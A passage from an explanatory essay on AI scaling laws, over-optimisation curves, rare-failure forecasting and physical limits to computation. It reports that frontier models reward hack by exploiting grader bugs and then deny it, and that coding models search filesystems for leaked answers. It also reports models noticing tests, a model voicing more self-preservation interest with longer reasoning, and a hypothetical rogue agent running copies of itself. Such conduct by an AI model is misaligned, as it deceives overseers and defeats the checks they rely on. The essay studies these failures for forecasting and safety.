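Here τ measures training time, m is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) and ℓ is its number of layers. The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the model becomes confident, softmax shrinks the correction from each training step. The width term arises because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so they interfere with each other. The depth term falls as layers are added because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors.

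A network of this kind has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so the width and depth terms both fall as 1/N^(1/3). Loss also falls as 1/D^(1/3), because more training time means more tokens. A developer who divides extra computation C equally between size and data reduces the avoidable loss as 1/C^(1/6), so 100 times the computation should cut it by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 2.3 in the Chinchilla example above.

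The corrected exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close enough to one third to make this theory plausible. But Liu and Gore call it a hypothesis that needs more verification, and the explanation based on text can also produce exponents of this size. Their theory doesn't predict the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, which depend on the data and the network's design. AI developers therefore have to measure these constants again whenever they change their methods, unlike physicists, who can use the same R for every thin gas.

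### Thermodynamics of training

A closer parallel with physics concerns the training process. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, picture loss as the height of a landscape in which a river runs along the floor of a steep valley. Their toy model is

loss = c(y) + ½a(y)x²,

where y is the position along the river, x is the distance from the valley floor and a is the steepness of the sides. Training moves slowly down the river while random noise knocks the model quickly from side to side.

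The learning rate corresponds to temperature, T. At a constant learning rate, the sideways movement adds ½T to the loss on average (in suitable units), however steep the valley is. Physicists call this result equipartition, and it also holds for a particle on a spring in a warm gas.

The toy model also shows how noise affects progress along the river. The average slope in that direction is c′(y) + ½a′(y)⟨x²⟩, where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance from the floor. Equipartition gives ⟨x²⟩ = T/a, so the slope becomes

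c′(y) + T × a′(y)/(2a(y)).

The second term pushes the model away from places where the valley narrows, and the push is stronger at higher learning rates. Lowering the rate weakens the push and lets the model settle closer to the valley floor. This helps explain why developers often keep the rate steady for most of training and reduce it at the end.

These results assume that the loss landscape is shaped like a river valley, and they may not hold if it isn't. They may help developers train models more efficiently, but they don't describe how a model behaves after training.

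### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is only an indirect guide to what a model can do, which is what most people care about. In the best case, a benchmark score changes smoothly with loss, and researchers can fit a simple curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works on 46 tasks from an earlier project. Only 18 (39%) followed the expected curve. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

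Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure each model's loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text, the training data that had looked better for one question-answering task looked worse. Another task had an irregular trend in one project and a smooth one in a second project, which used a different number of answer choices.

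The 39% figure reflects common practice with fairly small models, and better methods might raise it. Some tasks may have seemed to lack a trend only because the models were too similar in loss. Loss is also a better guide to ability when the training data stays the same. According to research that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 paper, models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities even if their designs differ. But developers often change their data, so this condition rarely holds for long.

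### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Researchers call these abilities emergent, but they disagree about how many truly are. Part of the abruptness comes from how benchmarks are scored.

Suppose an answer has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer earns a point only if every step is right. The model's score is then p^10:

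| Accuracy per step | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily at each step, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A benchmark that gave credit for each correct step would show a smooth trend.

This explains some sudden jumps but not all. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that other researchers have found abilities that still appear abruptly under different metrics. Even when a better metric shows a smooth trend, a user may need the whole answer to be right. Predicting when a model will get the whole answer right requires knowing how accuracy per step depends on loss, how many steps the task has, and whether errors on different steps are independent.

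OpenAI's recent figures show how hard it is to predict capabilities from loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Its values include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI measures these on its own code, so they aren't comparable with the Chinchilla figures. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but that forecast would be hard to check unless someone specified the capabilities.

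### The same loss with different abilities

Pretraining loss also misses everything that happens in later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, who led the scaling research of 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

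| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is less capable than o1 or o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5 while loss stayed at 0.279.

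A capability forecast must account for at least the strength of the pretrained model and the effect of later training. The formula with N and D covers only the pretrained model's strength.

### Trends over time

Forecasters often plot capability against the date instead of using the formula. Such a trend combines the effects of bigger budgets, better methods and the scaling laws, so it can break whenever one of them changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found such a break in OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times as fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

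The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty F for each benchmark at the same time. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−s(C − F))),

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

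In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The leading model at the start of that period, o1-mini, scored about 136, so the trend would have reached roughly 167 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, well above the trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. According to Epoch AI, growth had also sped up earlier, becoming almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

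The index is reported to one decimal place, but its margins of error span several points. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 had 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0), so either could have been the better model.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. No known scale of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If so, a model scoring 170 is more capable than one scoring 150, but the gap between them can't be said to equal the gap between 150 and 130. A straight line on the index could be a curve on another reasonable scale. This weakens claims about acceleration, though less so when several different measures accelerate together.

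Time horizons are easier to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In February 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and later revised the estimate to about 12 hours. The interval was wide because the test had too few tasks hard enough for the model. *My picture of the present in AI* describes this benchmark as mostly saturated, so it can't measure the strongest models of late 2026 well.

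A model with a 12-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and its horizon for 80% reliability is much shorter, so it may not be able to replace someone for a 12-hour shift. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which many jobs lack. Time horizon reflects real work more closely than loss does, but an employer would still have to test the model on the job.

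### The same computation with better methods

A law that links computation to capability holds for one training recipe, a particular combination of data, network design and training methods. Developers keep improving their recipes, so they need less computation each year to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues estimate this algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates of about threefold or fourfold. The difference matters for long forecasts because, after three years, threefold annual progress makes a given amount of computation 27 times as effective, and sixfold progress makes it 216 times as effective.

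There may be no single figure for how much a new method improves training efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, one method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Someone who measured the method only in small runs would greatly underestimate its value in large ones.

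Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

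This is a practical problem because, as 机器之心 notes, AI laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models. Lawmakers needed a rule that regulators could apply without examining a model's workings, which is what a macroscopic law should offer. But models trained with that much computation become more capable every year. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single training run, though computation would remain very important for experiments.

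The cost of using models has fallen even faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year on average. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold drop is far larger than the average rate would give, so the average is a poor guide to any one task.

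### Competence without a goal

Scaling laws forecast an agent's competence but not its goals. In Yudkowsky's airport example, they would help predict how well his friend drives, but not where he is going. Loss, capability scores and time horizons can indicate whether an AI office assistant will soon be able to break into a server. They don't show whether it will try, or whether its mistakes will be consistent. Error-incoherence is meant to measure that consistency.

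Developers could use reinforcement learning to train one copy of a pretrained model to accept being switched off and another to resist. Both copies would still have the same N, D and pretraining loss, and they might well get the same benchmark scores.

Capability could still be correlated with good or bad behaviour in the models that companies actually build. 机器之心 reports one comparison from Kaplan's article, of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Haiku 5.5, the model with the weakest pretraining, had a misalignment score of 3.19 in Anthropic's automated tests, and Fable 5.2, the one with the strongest, had 2.67 (lower is better). But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better score.

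## Laws for failures under optimisation and repeated use

Developers make an AI system more capable by optimising it against some measure, and the measure is rarely exactly what they want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

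- Regressional: the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall people who can't play.
- Extremal: the link between measure and goal breaks at extreme values, as when longer answers are better up to a page but not up to fifty pages.
- Causal: something else drives both the measure and the goal, so padding an answer doesn't make it informative, even though informative answers tend to be long.
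- Adversarial: someone manipulates the measure, like a programmer who earns a bonus for each bug fixed and writes bugs in order to fix them.

A developer can't use this version of the law to decide when to stop training, because it contains no quantities.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model is optimised against a proxy for it. In the common training method it studied, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then optimise a language model against its score, which is a proxy for what people want. Measuring what people want directly would have taken too many human judgements, so the study treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from that model's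 choices and supplied the proxy.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. If the starting policy gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the new one gives it with probability P(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all answers of

P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy always gives one answer that used to have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, which is about 2.6 in this case.

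They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The rise in true reward, R, followed a different curve for each:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the best-of-n formula. True reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, returns to zero when d is 10, and is negative after that, so the model ends up worse than it started. The proxy score rises throughout. Nobody would reach the peak with these made-up constants, because a d of 5 takes about 200 billion samples. The real constants put the peak at a smaller d, and true reward did turn down within the range that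 Gao and colleagues tested.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula still held when the experiment was then extended to n = 60,000. This was a proper advance prediction, but the extrapolation was smaller than the values of n suggest, because d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

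A developer can partly predict α and β before the failure. Both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the developer could estimate them for a large reward model from several small ones. But each estimate requires the true reward, which was available only because another model was used in place of people. The constants are also specific to one method of optimisation. Reinforcement learning required a much larger d than best-of-n for the same effect, so d can't serve as a common scale for optimisation as temperature does for heat.

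The shape of the curve isn't certain either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, but that the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fits about as well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, true reward can rise by at most

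σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so a divergence above 8.7 can't raise the limit of 4.2σ. Ten times as much data would raise it only to 4.7σ.

This bound gives developers a stopping point before anything goes wrong. However, p is an idealisation with no obvious way to measure it, and the formula doesn't predict how far true reward falls if developers optimise past that point. When Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable reward grew with the data, √(log M) fitted very well (R² = 0.992 for their smallest reward model), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990).

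### When more optimisation must hurt

How badly a proxy fails depends on how rare its very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an answer and X is the error. The paper distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are vanishingly rare (as with human heights), from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are more common (as with fortunes).

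Suppose that under the starting policy the error in the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x². A new policy could behave like the old one, except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one with an error of a million. The average proxy reward rises by 10 and the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, but the answers are no more useful than before. Developers often penalise KL divergence to prevent over-optimisation, but the penalty for this policy would be almost zero. If the error exceeded x with probability e^(−x) instead, raising the average reward by 10 in the same way would require a divergence of about 10.

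Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in usefulness. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy ever more useful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top-scoring options.

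Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that one of the models would score too highly. Using the best such text in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the largest random sample was 30,000 texts, which is too few to show how a one-in-a-billion text would score. The good result also requires the error to be independent of usefulness, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

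Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a very capable agent with a fixed objective must do badly. Their objectives reward outcomes and ignore how the agent got there. A robot acting at random falls over and does little harm, while one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between the two. To keep a fully capable agent above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

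D/p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows with the gap between the threshold and what the skilful pursuit of an arbitrary goal would achieve.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs 2.3 billion bits, which would take at least 2.3 billion yes-or-no judgements to supply. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset has only 300,000 comparisons. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, and language models train on much more text than that. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement, perhaps millions of terabytes. How alarming the result is depends on the values of D and p, and Marklund and colleagues' figures are illustrations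 rather than measurements.

The proof also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of the others. People's values don't fit this assumption, since anyone who learns that we dislike one blackout can guess that we would dislike another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but they still assume that the values of different groups are independent.

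They also prove that, under mild conditions, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation will improve on the starting point, however little information people provide. They call this Goldilocks' law. It matches the rising part of the over-optimisation curve. The proof shows that a safe amount of optimisation exists but does not identify it.

### Cheating on real tasks

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. By 2025, frontier models were doing this by reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. The same models disavowed such cheating when asked.

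Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step office and programming tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as a file of answers left for the grader. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the idea that more optimisation against a score leads to more exploitation of it. However, the two models also differ in the rest of their later training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a frontier model can have an exploit rate of 0% on these tasks.

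A cheating rate measured on easy tasks doesn't carry over to hard ones. Models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found the same pattern in frontier coding models. He gave them problems they hadn't seen, in an environment where the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model still looked for it, searching the project's history and then the rest of the filesystem, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. If he is right, a forecaster would need to know about flaws in the training environments, which outsiders rarely do.

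Developers can do better, at least for loopholes they know about. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before starting a reinforcement learning run, when hacking would take over. They defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. How often a model hacked before training was not enough to predict the onset, because some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

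Deng and colleagues' simulator is a good example of coarse-graining. It ignores the network's parameters and tracks only the probabilities that the model solves each programming problem, hacks it, or does something else. At each step it draws some attempts at random and updates the probabilities according to which attempts earned rewards. Success on one problem can also change the probabilities on others. Deng and colleagues estimated the strength of these effects from 10 training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight new training plans.

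The simulator predicted the median onset with a typical error of 11.3%. Estimating it from five real runs of the same plan gave an error of 23.5% and took more compute. The simulator also helped Deng and colleagues choose orders for the training problems that delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with standard orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, tended to make the onset earlier.

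The constants can be known before a particular run fails only because earlier runs failed in the same way. The simulator needs the same pool of problems, a known loophole and a detector that recognises the hack. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for an earlier sign of hacking. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that, when probed directly, already showed an understanding of how the evaluator worked.

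### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Some failures need no extra optimisation, only enough use. If a model fails once in a million queries, and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A test of 1,000 queries would miss this failure 99.9% of the time. Even a failure rate of 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 failures in a million queries, has a 5% chance of going undetected in such a test. These probabilities also assume that failures are independent, but failures will cluster if users share a prompt that triggers them or if agents copy each other's cheating.

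Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of a test in which nothing goes wrong. A query that produces a safe answer today may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They measured this chance for each query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then looked at how the chance for the riskiest query grows with the number of queries, n. Calling that chance Q, they found that it roughly follows

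−log Q = c/n^k,

with constants c and k that they estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In other words, −log Q shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Here is an invented example, in which the factor is two thirds:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one causes the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
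| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Some were much worse, and across all their settings the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

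They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions, given up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

This law comes closest of the failure laws to having constants that are known in advance, because a developer can estimate them without seeing a failure. But someone must already know which failure to look for. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to deployments a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models handle billions of queries a day.

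The assumption about the distribution is the weak point. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that causes a failure 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten riskiest queries will be the wrong ones to extrapolate from. A million real queries would include about 100 of the unusual kind and produce about ten failures. Something like this happened in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applied a forecast of this type to toxic prompts from real chatbot users. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models. The paper's remedy is to train models so that the riskiest inputs in a small sample are a better guide to those in a large one, which in effect makes the models fit the law.

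The constants don't transfer well between models, either. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied greatly with the model and the mix of prompts.

### Trends that reverse

All these forecasts extrapolate a trend, and some trends reverse. In inverse scaling, performance gets worse with an increase in something that usually helps, such as model size. Researchers have found that some larger models repeat popular falsehoods more often or show more social bias than smaller ones.

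*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning has the same effect. One of its tasks describes an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less.

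As with error-incoherence, long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion, at least in DeepSeek R1, which set its own reasoning length. But Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell with longer reasoning when the researchers set the reasoning budget. In a separate set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to find such reversals, so the results don't show how common they are, but they do show that reversals are hard to predict. On tasks where larger models do worse, accuracy declined little with longer reasoning, so a decline with model size didn't predict a decline with reasoning length. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks also stayed high with extended reasoning, so a developer who had tested only those would not have seen the problem.

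## Physical and computational limits

Researchers must measure the constants in scaling laws and failure forecasts again for each kind of model. Physical and computational limits apply to every agent, whatever its goals and training, because they apply to every physical process or every computation. To help predict what an agent can't do, such a limit should be certain and close enough to what agents actually do to rule something out, but few limits meet both conditions.

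### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

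Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit can release heat. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible inputs give the same output, 0. A NOT gate loses no information, so in principle it can run without releasing heat.

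Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, such as NOT. Landauer's limit is therefore the minimum energy needed to erase information, not to compute. Reversible computing takes more time and memory, according to *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025). The paper also describes an experiment that erased a bit stored in a tiny particle held by laser light, using close to the minimum energy.

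The limit is very secure, but present hardware is nowhere near it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient chips of the present type could become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Storing a bit reliably already takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. Their estimate, which they meant to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten, is a ceiling some 200 times above the processors of 2023:

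| | Per second, from one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 4-bit operations, processors of 2023 | about 2 × 10^22 |
| 4-bit operations, estimated ceiling | about 5 × 10^24 |
| Erased bits, Landauer's limit | about 3.5 × 10^29 |

An operation in the first row uses as much energy as erasing 15 million bits at Landauer's limit. The real gap is smaller, because even an ideal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation.

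*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a much larger gap, of 10^19 to 10^20. That figure seems to count only the bits needed to specify each token a language model writes, not the computation needed to choose it. A perfectly reversible computer might do that computation using almost no energy, but nobody has designed one that could run a large model. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) more sensibly calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

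The limit for ordinary chips matters more, but it isn't a law of physics. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that hardware that uses random thermal motion instead of suppressing it could recognise handwritten digits with less than a ten-millionth of the energy that ordinary chips use. The estimate is for a small network, and the paper only simulates the hardware.

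Forecasts of when chips will reach such limits have a poor record. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that efficiency would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, based on a doubling every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. But Ho and colleagues report that the doubling time lengthened to about 2.7 years after 2000. At that rate, the same improvement would take 26 to 103 years, and Ho and colleagues' own 200-fold ceiling would be about 20 years away. Industry forecasts from the early 2000s were instead too pessimistic. They predicted that leakage would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade, but a 2014 study put its share below 2%.

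Energy also limits how much an agent can compute, but not how well it thinks. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt could power 50 million brains.

### The fastest possible computer and the speed of light

Lloyd calculated a limit on the speed of any computer, whatever its design. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains mc² = 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

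The H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Nearly all the energy in a real computer is in the mass of its particles, and the computer uses billions of electrons to represent a single bit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit on computing speed by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. No plausible machine comes close even to these lower limits, so a forecaster who knew only Lloyd's limit could rule out almost nothing.

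The speed of light is an equally certain limit, and it matters much more in practice. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 GPU. However intelligent it is, an agent in London can't learn about an event in Sydney, 17,000 kilometres away, in less than 57 milliseconds. To respond within 50 milliseconds, it needs a copy in Australia that can act without waiting for instructions.

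### What limits AI now

Developers face much more ordinary limits, such as power supply, and these change over time. *Photons = Tokens* cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token. At those rates, a gigawatt would produce between 140 million and 2.8 billion tokens a second, enough for 1.4 to 28 million agents each writing 100 tokens a second. Power therefore limits how many copies of itself a rogue agent can run, but one megawatt would still support 1,400 to 28,000 copies, and that number grows as models use less energy per token.

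Training needs a lot of power for a short time. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that a single large run uses tens of gigawatt-hours. At a one-gigawatt site, a 30-gigawatt-hour run would take 30 hours. In practice, training takes weeks or months, partly because developers have fewer chips than a one-gigawatt site could power and partly because the chips reach only about half their theoretical speed.

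Communication delay depends on how developers divide the work. Suppose a training run makes a million sequential updates across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. A round trip at the speed of light takes 6.7 milliseconds. If the sites exchange results once per update, the delay adds about two hours. If they split the model's layers between them and need 200 one-way transfers per update, it adds about eight days. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so developers prefer to keep the chips that exchange data most often in the same building.

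In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, given communication delays and the likely supply of power, chips and data. Power was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10^29 operations. That is at least 2,000 times what Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The estimate may still prove right, since it concerned what would be possible rather than what companies would choose to do. But capability rose quickly without runs of that size, so the estimate would have been a poor guide to how capable models could become.

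Limits on data have moved too. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers predicted that developers would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they revised their methods and put the date for public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have also found other ways to improve models, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All these limits relate closely to what AI systems do, but they are patterns fitted to data about an industry that has strong reasons to get round them.

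### Forecasts that need ever more precision

Some systems limit what any agent can predict, however much computing power it has. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every τ days, an initial error of δ reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, after

τ × log₂(Δ/δ) days.

Suppose temperature errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 degrees. An agent that measures today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees can forecast 10 days ahead, because an error of 0.1 degrees must double five times to reach 3.2.

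| Useful forecast | Error allowed today |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 degrees |
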